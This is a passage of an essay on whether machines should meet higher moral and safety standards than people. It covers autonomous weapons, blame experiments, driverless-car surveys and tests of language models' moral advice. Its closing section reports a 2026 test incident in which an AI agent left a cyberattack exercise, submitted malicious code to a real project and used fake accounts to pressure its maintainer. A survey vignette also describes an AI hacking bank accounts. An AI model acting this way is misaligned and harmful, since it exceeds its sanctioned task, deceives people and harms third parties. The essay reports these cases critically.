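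A broader reply is that the stakes should determine how reliable an agent must be, whether it is a person or a machine. Simpson and Müller say engineers would set the required reliability of a bridge by weighing the cost of building it, its value, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. The same considerations apply to a drug, a weapon or a surgeon. This is a convincing objection to any flat rule that machines must be, say, ten times safer than people, because some machines, such as film recommenders, can often be wrong without doing much harm.

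But most of the case for demanding more still holds, because scale, correlated error and unfairly shared risk are all part of the stakes. The argument from excuses is weakened the most. A surgeon's error harms the patient just as much when the surgeon is tired, so if the stakes justify demanding fewer errors from surgical robots, they also justify shorter shifts for surgeons.

### When no failure rate is low enough

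Some philosophers think that certain decisions should stay with people even if machines would make fewer mistakes. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections to autonomous weapons that are meant to hold no matter how good the technology becomes. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a computer to follow. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replies that machines can learn from examples without such a list. Language models have since made this reply much stronger.

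Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also separate three kinds of mistake. A weapon could get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a farmer for a fighter. It could carry out a sound decision badly, for example by firing too late. Or it could make a moral mistake. They accept that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than soldiers do. In the blog's hypothetical example, a soldier with sound moral judgement chooses the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier would mean 15 more wrongful attacks in every 100.

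Their other objection is that an agent who decides to kill should act for the right reasons. A weapon might spare every civilian without ever doing so because civilians matter. They compare the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but doesn't care about the moral reasons behind them. Many people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, even if their records were excellent.

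*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right one but may not. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also disputes the objection that using such weapons is wrong because they cannot act for the right reasons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom were among the objection's original proponents, later acknowledged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant.

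Even in 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser thought that a large enough improvement over human soldiers could outweigh their objection. In practice, this means requiring a margin of improvement, but they don't say how large. Fifteen fewer wrongful attacks in every 100 might be enough. Another option is to limit where the weapon operates. *A case for “killer robots”* reports a 2018 proposal by Burri that a conscientious officer should deploy such weapons only where the weapons can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. The officer would then have moral reasons for deploying the weapon, even though the weapon had none for firing.

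Susienka's argument concerns courts and hospitals. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that might save a patient's life, and every expert agrees with the decision. Susienka argues that the patient still deserves a decision made by someone who understands what it means for her life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. It is part of recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. In her view, software can't show this respect, however accurate it is, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share our vulnerability.

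She thinks delegation also harms the people who delegate. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the person in front of her may start to question the law. If she only passes on a computer's sentence, she can more easily avoid the question.

Human decisions often lack this kind of respect as well. A judge who gets through a case in three minutes may give the defendant no more recognition than a computer would. Susienka also says people deserve a judgement about their own case rather than a report about people like them. But doctors and judges, too, rely on what they learned from earlier cases. Her argument gives us reason to demand more of human institutions, whether or not they use machines.

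Susienka expects that supervisors would rarely overrule a machine's decisions, so having a person sign them off would not be enough. A doctor would come closer to what Susienka wants by treating the machine's prediction as evidence, making the decision personally and explaining it to the patient.

Susienka proposes a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which ones. She acknowledges that a machine may sometimes be the best option, and that people who have suffered from biased courts might prefer an AI judge. A right that people can waive would suit both those who want a human to decide and those who prefer a machine. A patient could insist on a doctor even if the machine made fewer mistakes, accepting the extra risk for herself.

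This argument mostly doesn't apply to the retirement assistant, because a client who learns that her money will run out when she is 76 still decides for herself when to retire. The argument would apply if the firm let the assistant decide whether she could withdraw her savings early to pay for her husband's surgery.

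## What experiments and surveys show people expect of machines

Susienka would let the public choose which decisions only a person may make. Psychologists have been asking the public about machines' moral choices for more than a decade, mostly with short written stories. In a typical experiment, all participants read about the same act, but some read that a person did it and others that a machine did. If the groups judge the act differently, they may be applying a double standard or responding to a relevant difference between the person and the machine.

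### Trolleys and missiles

The earliest direct comparison of humans and robots, *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), used a version of the trolley problem in which the agent can sacrifice one person to save four. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, people expected the robot, more than the human, to make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. They generally thought the human was allowed to make the sacrifice, but they blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

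This looks like a different rule for robots, and it isn't limited to Americans. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel judgements in the United States and Japan. They suggest that people understand human inaction more easily than a robot's. A bystander may freeze in horror, but people question a robot's purpose when it does nothing.

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, moved the dilemma to a war, and the pattern changed. In the story, a missile strike would stop terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing, but it might kill a child. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches or cancels it. Each of the 720 participants read one version. They blamed the pilot more than the machines for cancelling the strike and less for launching it. The effect was small (d = 0.22, or about a fifth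 of the typical spread in people's ratings). A second experiment with 549 people found a similar effect (d = 0.26). A third, with 556, called the drone "autonomous" only once, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

In the later experiments, participants also said what the agent should do, before they learned what it did. Support for launching was 83% for the pilot, 83% for the AI and 80% for the drone. People therefore applied the same rule to all three but blamed them differently. Malle and colleagues think this is because a pilot who launches is following orders and a pilot who cancels is defying them, while people see a machine as further outside the chain of command. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5 on a 100-point scale, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

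These averages leave out everyone who said that a machine can't make moral decisions. In the first experiment, they were 29% of the people who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone. Most of them gave the machine little or no blame, so the published figures overstate how much the public as a whole would blame a drone.

### An innocent fisherman

In a trolley story, saving more lives requires acting, so it is hard to tell whether people want a robot to save more lives or to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) uses a story in which the rescuer has to act either way. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three end up in the sea. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two people who caused the accident.

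In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of the lifeguard's decision from 1 to 7. They gave the robot 1.01 points more for saving the fisherman than for saving the motorboaters (d = 0.60). For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant. These participants preferred the robot to save the one innocent person, whereas participants in the trolley experiments had wanted it to save the greater number.

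Sundvall and colleagues found the same pattern in eight experiments with 3,752 participants and a web survey with about 19,000. When everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally guilty, people preferred that a robot rescuer save more lives. In one experiment, the rescuer could save either one fisherman or one motorboater. Participants strongly disapproved of saving the motorboater, but they judged robots no more harshly than humans. In general, the gap between judgments of robots and humans was widest when the rescuer made the worst choice available.

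In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Michael Laakasuo, one of the researchers, says that people have similar moral expectations of robots and humans but expect robots to be better at meeting them. Sundvall suggests that a human's bad decision can seem like an understandable lapse, while a robot's seems like a programming error. That would be a sensible reason for concern, because a programming error will probably happen again. But participants judged a single rescue, and nobody asked them how often a robot may fail.

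### Accidents and bad intentions

César Hidalgo led dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged the same act done by either a human or a machine. He summarises the results in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this idea with 625 people in Britain. Each read nine stories about "Alice", who was a human or one of four kinds of machine. In one story, Alice digs up a grave with an excavator without noticing. In another, she sets pay rises and consistently gives women less. Participants rated how wrong, how harmful and how intentional each act was. The researchers then worked out how the ratings of harm and intention predicted the ratings of wrongness, with every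 rating on a scale from 0 to 1:

- For humans, wrongness = 0.161 + 0.372 × intention + 0.204 × harm + 0.226 × intention × harm.
- For machines, wrongness = 0.199 + 0.216 × intention + 0.334 × harm + 0.158 × intention × harm.

Putting some invented cases into these equations shows what they imply:

| Act | Harm | Intention | Wrongness if a human did it | Wrongness if a machine did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
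| Serious accident | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Serious deliberate harm | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Minor deliberate harm | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

People judge a machine more harshly than a human for an accident, but judge the human more harshly for deliberate harm. If this carries over to financial advice, a client will be angrier with an AI assistant that gives her the wrong year by mistake than with a human adviser who makes the same mistake. If they lie to her about the year, she will be angrier with the adviser.

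Hidalgo's slogan exaggerates the difference, because intention still matters when people judge machines. Its effect, apart from that of harm, is a little over half as large as when they judge humans. Harm and intention together explain 51% of the variation in judgements of humans but only 27% for machines, so something else must affect judgements of machines, even if it is only confusion about what a machine's intention would be. People judged a machine more as they would a human when the researchers described it as able to plan and act, but not when they described it as able to feel.

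### Drivers and driverless cars

A team at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf found a more uniform bias. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), participants saw sketches of a vehicle that could not brake or avoid a collision. It either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated each choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

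In the first experiment, with 360 people, human drivers received an average rating of 3.64 and driverless cars 3.18. In the second, with 755 people, the averages were 3.39 and 2.86. Drivers were rated higher than cars regardless of who died or how many pedestrians were on the road. Participants rated both drivers and cars higher for choices that saved more lives. The first experiment gave weak evidence that the number of lives mattered more for cars, but the larger second experiment did not.

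The second experiment also included a car whose driving system was named Alina. It averaged 3.11, so the name closed nearly half of the gap. Making a machine seem more human had the opposite effect in the Finnish rescue story, where participants judged an android that saved the motorboaters most harshly. They judged a floating drone as harshly only if the story gave it a humanlike ability to decide for itself.

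The drivers and the cars also may not have done the same thing. A driver who steers into the obstacle gives up her own life, and one who hits the pedestrians saves it. A car has no life of its own at stake, only other people's. Some of the leniency towards drivers may therefore reflect a relevant difference.

### Why the results disagree

Other studies disagree about whether people blame machines more or less than humans. According to *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), much of the earlier research found that people blame machines less for moral transgressions, while some found equal blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than its human partner when both made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation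 tested.

Part of the disagreement arises because researchers ask different questions. A participant can think that a drone did something terrible but that blaming it is pointless, so questions about wrongness and blame may get opposite answers.

People's judgments also depend on what the machine does. Sundvall and colleagues describe a study in which people judged robot nurses more harshly than human nurses for medicating a patient by force. When the nurse refused to do so, people judged the robot as favourably as the human or more so. This result doesn't fit the claim that people simply hold machines to a higher standard, and neither does the finding that people blame a human pilot more than a machine for cancelling a strike.

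One explanation fits most of the experiments. When people judge another person, they consider the motives and circumstances behind the act, such as panic, orders, self-preservation or malice, which can excuse the person or make the act seem worse. They imagine fewer of these for a machine, so they pay more attention to what it did and what happened next. As a result, they are less forgiving of a machine's honest mistake and condemn it less for an apparently deliberate wrong. This is an interpretation of separate experiments, none of which tested it across the whole range of cases.

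### How much safer a driverless car must be

Surveys about driverless cars measure something closer to the safety margin a regulator might set. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 Chinese respondents whether they found various levels of risk acceptable, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Some respondents answered about human-driven cars and the others about self-driving ones. Comparing the two groups' answers showed that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally acceptable. That means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, which is close to one of the strict thresholds that, in RAND's scenarios, led to more deaths by delaying the cars' introduction.

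In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent put similar questions to 549 South Koreans and compared their answers with those of the Chinese respondents. For deaths, the Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers, and the Chinese wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe. For injuries, the figure was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China. For property damage, it was 3.5 in both countries.

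The respondents also rejected the risk they already live with. The table gives yearly road deaths per million people:

| Country | Half would accept from human drivers | Half would accept from self-driving cars | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 | 2.2 | 85 |
| China | 2.1 | 0.5 | 188 |

Taken literally, the Chinese answers require self-driving cars to be 376 times as safe as existing traffic, and human drivers to become about 90 times as safe. People who give these answers still travel by road because they need to get to work. The ratio between the two figures is more useful than either figure alone, but it is calculated from standards that people don't follow in practice.

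Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving car, and their lower trust in it explained the difference. Perhaps they didn't believe the car was as safe as the researchers said.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

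A driver who believes the safety figures may still think they don't apply to her. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed 1,745 Americans and asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the lowest threshold RAND considered. Respondents who thought they drove more safely demanded safer cars.

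Most drivers can be better than average if a few terrible ones cause many of the accidents, just as 90 of the 100 financial advisers in the earlier example were better than the average adviser. Shariff and colleagues therefore asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves against other drivers. Only half of drivers can rank in the safer half, but the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, likewise concludes that most drivers may not consider a car acceptably safe if it is only safer than the average human.

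Overconfidence goes along with high demands of self-driving cars, but it may not cause them. In a test with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. On average, this lowered people's ranking of themselves from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. These people then demanded less of a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car didn't change significantly.

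The same experiment shows how large the double standard is. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human who drove them to be safer than 68%, a difference of 11 percentile points. Both standards are much higher than ordinary human driving.

### Predicting machine morality and demanding it

People can demand a lot of machines while predicting that they will behave badly. In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), 331 people in Britain read either that AI would surpass human intelligence or that it would never match it. They then rated how moral future AI would be compared with a human, from −3 (much less moral) to 3 (much more moral). The average was −1.65 for the less intelligent AI and −1.16 for the more intelligent one. They also expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and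 more dangerous. In another pilot, 374 people were told that experts had confirmed that a fictional system called OmegaAI could find promising vaccines. They rated it −0.76 on average, still below the human level of 0.

People are more favourable when a machine only enforces rules that somebody else has made, such as by checking suppliers against a ban on forced labour. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI above humans in this role. Participants thought that an AI, unlike a human inspector, would have no ulterior motives. This may be too trusting, because the company that sets up the AI can have ulterior motives, like the retirement firm that favours its own funds.

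People are willing to hold a machine responsible when it chooses harmful means on its own. In one vignette from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. The user had made only an innocent request, so this result doesn't reveal a double standard. A fairer comparison would replace the AI with a human assistant who hacked into the same accounts.

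Respondents in *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) demanded significantly more accuracy from AI tools at work than at home. This fits the view that the stakes should determine how reliable a machine must be, but the survey recorded stated preferences and did not compare AI with humans.

### What people will accept and what is justified

This research is most useful for predicting what people will accept. Driverless cars can't save lives if nobody will ride in them, so a regulator who allows cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers should know how few Americans said they would ride in one. But predicting behaviour this way relies on answers to a hypothetical question, and Shariff and colleagues note that nervous passengers often relax soon after getting into a driverless car. They also ran their experiment on overconfidence in May 2018, two months after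 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

The moral vignettes are further from real life. Most involve unavoidable deaths and outcomes that the agent knows in advance, conditions that are rare on the road and unheard of in a retirement firm. Each participant in the missile, rescue and road-accident experiments also judged only one kind of agent. We know that the groups' judgments differed, but not whether any participant would defend judging a robot and a human differently after seeing both cases.

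Better experiments would improve predictions of what people expect of machines, but they couldn't establish which standard is justified. Shariff and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two vaccines. The first had a 2% chance of not working. The second had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants preferred the first. Among 10,000 people, that choice leaves 100 more unprotected to spare one from harm by the vaccine. Koehler and Gershoff call this *betrayal aversion*, a special dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. It helps explain why a death caused by a driverless car provokes such anger, but a health minister who followed this preference would probably let more people fall ill.

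A popular demand deserves less weight if it depends on a false belief, such as most drivers' belief that they are in the top quarter of drivers, and more if there is a good reason for it, such as the danger that one fault will affect every car at once. The surveys mostly record how much safety people want, not why they want it. Correcting a false belief and asking again, as Shariff and colleagues did, can rule out one bad reason. People still wanted safer cars after that correction, but their demand could rest on another mistake.

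People's wishes can also matter morally in their own right, especially when they are the ones at risk. This gives a passenger a strong claim to refuse a ride in a driverless car for any reason. She has a weaker claim to keep the car off the road, because other people may want to use it and banning it may lead to more deaths. Regulators shouldn't treat a survey only of whether people would ride in a driverless car as a vote on whether to allow such cars.

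## AI models tested against ordinary people and ethicists

Most participants in these surveys and experiments judged hypothetical machines. When researchers show people moral explanations and advice from real language models, people often prefer them to those written by humans. A model whose writing is preferred in this way has met the ordinary-human standard for one task, writing about right and wrong. How useful this is to a regulator depends on whose writing the model's was compared with and how the researchers scored the comparison.

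### Explaining why robbery is wrong

Aharoni and colleagues tested GPT-4, a model OpenAI has since replaced several times. Their 299 participants, all American adults, read ten pairs of explanations, one by GPT-4 and one by a person, before they knew that a machine was involved. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which writer was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and favoured GPT-4 on almost every question.

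The undergraduates GPT-4 outperformed were taking an introductory philosophy course. Sixty-eight students wrote answers and the researchers used the best ones, so the model did better than some of the stronger students in the class. But the questions were not hard. In one, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passer-by at gunpoint. The student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both correctly judged his act wrong, as nearly anyone would, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations for a verdict they already accepted.

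Under the ordinary-human standard, a regulator would have had to pass GPT-4 on this task. The regulator could still refuse to let it advise anyone, because people mostly pay advisers for help with questions whose answers are not obvious.

### Advice from a model and from a columnist

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the New York Times. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

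GPT-4o may have had help, because its training data could have included some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style, so that readers would compare the advice and not the prose. And they added judges who knew more about ethics. Some participants chose the more useful of two unlabelled pieces of advice:

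| Judges | Share of choices favouring GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics scholars and clergy | 55.5% |
| Everyone | 57% |

Only the public's preference and the overall figure were statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, and their result is compatible with a true preference for GPT-4 anywhere between about 34% and 75%, so we can't tell from it whether experts agree with the public.

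Other participants rated one piece of advice at a time on a seven-point scale. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, which could easily be chance. Forcing people to choose can turn a very slight preference into a majority, so a company could truthfully advertise that most people prefer its model to a famous ethicist even though people find the two about equally useful.

These studies also use the expert differently from the Andersons, who wanted a machine to recommend what a trained ethicist would. Suppose Appiah tells a reader to confess to her sister, GPT-4o tells her to keep quiet, and most participants prefer GPT-4o's advice. GPT-4o would then beat the ethicist under Dillion and colleagues' scoring but fail the Andersons' standard. To decide which score is right, we would need to know whether the public or the philosopher is the better judge of advice, and neither study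 can show that.

### Noticing what matters

Readers who write to Appiah's ethics column do part of his work for him, because they have already noticed that they have a moral problem and have usually picked out the facts that bear on it. A retirement firm's client may do neither. Suppose she sends the assistant a long message about her new kitchen, her tax code and a cruise, and mentions in passing that her son "handles all the passwords now" and wants her to move her savings. A good adviser would notice that remark and ask about the son.

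Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, a paper in conference proceedings published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested this ability separately from others. They divided moral competence into five skills:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a case
- weighing how important each one is
- giving reasons why they matter
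- combining those reasons into a conclusion
- recognising what further information would help

Six AI models and a group of ordinary people answered questions about 12 short cases from earlier research. Another 590 people compared the answers two at a time, with no model names shown, and said which was better on each of five skills. On these cases, no model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any skill, and GPT-4o's were rated significantly better on four.

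Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words and mixed the important details with irrelevant ones. They also recruited 586 new judges and asked professional philosophers to answer the cases. This time, several models did worse than the humans.

The researchers gave each source of answers a score based on its wins and losses. If a model scores *d* points more than the ordinary people, a judge should prefer the model's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). For identifying what matters morally, the scores imply these chances of beating the ordinary person's answer:

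| Model | Cases from earlier research | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from ordinary people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. These results are roughly what one would expect from an assistant that gives sensible advice about elder fraud when asked about it, but misses the sentence about the passwords.

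The reversal is a good reason to distrust tidy test cases, though the experiments don't measure its size well. A different group of people wrote the human answers in each experiment, and each model's score is relative to those answers. If the second group wrote better answers, every model would look worse for that reason alone. The ordinary people's answers were also better than typical, because the researchers used only the best of several answers to each case. The newest model dates from early 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what current models detect.

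However, Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes work by Alina Landowska and Maciej Skórski suggesting that language models are often more sensitive than people to signs of harm, injustice or abuse of power in a text. The models labelled passages for moral content, which is closer to a content moderator's job than an adviser's. A model that flags every possible wrong could do well at this task and still fail to identify which one matters most to a client.

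The philosophers did no better than the ordinary people on any of the five skills. Training in ethics may add little in everyday cases, or the judges, who were members of the public, may not have recognised the experts' answers as better. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to hold machines to the standard of an expert.

### No agreed way to score

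Few tests examine the skills that Kilov and colleagues separated. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025:

| What the papers did | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Checked whether verdicts were consistent | 28 |
| Asked whether verdicts were reasonable, even if they differed from a reference answer | 10 |
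| Tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |
| Made the model find the moral issues in unfiltered information | 1 |

Scoring against a reference answer works well in arithmetic, but in ethics it can penalize a model for disagreeing with a mistaken majority, or for taking one side of a question on which reasonable people differ.

Even when researchers ask only whether a model agrees with people, the same data can support opposite answers. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard's team compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did,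 and good and neutral acts as better.

Both results can be true because some kinds of error don't lower a correlation. Suppose people rate four acts −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a model rates them −4, −2, 2 and 4. The correlation is perfect, though each of the model's ratings is twice the human one. A researcher who reported only the correlation would conclude that the model judges as people do. This error matters if a firm uses the model to predict how angry its clients will be, but it matters less if the firm wants good judgement, because the average person may not be angry to the right degree.

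Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics*, conclude that there is no agreed standard for evaluating machines' ethical competence. They complain that researchers rarely specify what they are testing. A machine might judge whether an act is wrong, compare several possible acts, or choose an act and carry it out, but researchers often present a test of one of these abilities as a test of ethics in general.

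They also ask who will act on the answer. In one of their examples, Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, also diabetic, keeps a supply in her house, but Hal doesn't have permission to go in. An AI adviser might reasonably tell Hal to break in and pay her back. It doesn't follow that a household robot should break into a house whenever it calculates that someone inside has something its owner needs. This is a problem for any test that scores a machine by what a good person would do in its place. Nearly all the tests in Snoswell and colleagues' survey frame their questions this way.

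Dennis and colleagues think dilemmas like Hal's have had too much attention. Someone about to buy a household robot mostly wants to know whether it will stop vacuuming to keep a child from falling down the stairs. No philosopher disputes that it should, so a test could have an answer key. The hard part would be setting up the situation to test the robot in.

### Fluent answers and suspicious readers

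Writing style can also influence human judges' ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, argues that participants preferred GPT-4's passages because of how they were written. Aharoni and colleagues had tried to limit this effect by capping the length of GPT-4's answers, but those answers still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. Kilov and colleagues also name style as a limitation of their own experiments, and suggest that future researchers have models rephrase the human answers or humans rephrase the models' answers. If the preference for the models' answers disappeared once both sets were equally well written, that would show that judges had been responding to the writing rather than the moral reasoning.

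How much writing style should count depends on the job. A retirement client benefits from hearing bad news in clear, gentle words, so style is part of how well an adviser treats people. But good prose should not raise the score of a system that decides who gets a hospital bed.

Judges may also mark an answer down because they think a machine wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed participants yes-or-no verdicts on 60 scenarios, with justifications, from people and from two old GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. In the most troubling moral scenarios, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed with the models' answers more than with the human ones. But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless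 of who had written them.

Garcia and colleagues call this a bias against AI, but the disagreement could also cause the belief, since a participant who dislikes an answer may decide that a machine wrote it. Participants did tend to reject cost-benefit calculations, perhaps because they expected machines to reason that way. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected their guesses about the source but had no direct link with whether they agreed.

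Meincke and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence on this point, because they decided at random who would know the source. They asked 642 people to choose between a human expert and an AI for ethical advice:

| What participants saw | Share choosing the human |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

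Knowing the source made people about seven percentage points more likely to choose the human's advice. Reading the advice made a much bigger difference, which suggests that most of the initial reluctance came from low expectations of the machine.

Ratings may be too high when raters don't know the source of the advice, because fluent prose impresses them, and too low when they do know, because they distrust the source. A regulator could collect both kinds of rating and treat a large difference between them as a warning. But both measure what people think of the advice, and the client in the example needs somebody to have noticed the passwords, which ratings don't show.

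### Advice that depends on the question

A reader who sees one good answer also can't tell what the model would have written if she had worded the question differently. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models lean towards inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people do. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the models in the same study also answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical.

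Suppose an adviser can't decide whether to tell a frightened client today that her savings will run out. The adviser asks a model, "Should I tell her today?" and gets the answer no. The answer might also have been no if the question had been "Should I keep this from her today?" Each answer could come with a thoughtful and humane explanation, and a judge who saw only one of them might rate it above Appiah's.

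In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' responses were highly sensitive even to trivial changes, such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models do not hold. They tested older models, but the frontier models that Libert and colleagues tested in 2026 had a similar weakness.

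The bias towards inaction varies between language models, however. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic dilemmas to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull a lever to divert the trolley, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. Asked whether to push the man off the footbridge, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time. The models' answers differed so much that a general finding about "AI" would have been wrong about at least one of them.

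Dennis and colleagues point out that even a single product changes. A company may retrain a model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust its safety rules without renaming it, so a test result can be out of date before a buyer reads it. They recommend that researchers record the exact version and settings, keep copies of the answers, and repeat the test to measure how much the model has changed. A human adviser's values can also change, but rarely overnight and for every client at once.

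### Giving the right answer and doing something else

All these tests measure a model's judgements about what somebody should do, but not its own moral decisions. Dennis and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot whose user asks it to make pornographic images of an ex-partner. The chatbot makes a moral judgement if it classifies the request as wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. Snoswell and colleagues think that the moral understanding of language models far exceeds their moral behaviour, and an incident in the summer of 2026 supports this view.

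In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model left the exercise, submitted malicious code to a real software project, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code (AISI, 2026). The attack failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

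Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) adds that two of the 19 actions AISI recorded came from an OpenAI model, and quotes Anthropic calling its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

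The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour. Those choices explain how the model was able to attack a stranger's project, but they are a weaker explanation of why it did so, since it had not been asked to.

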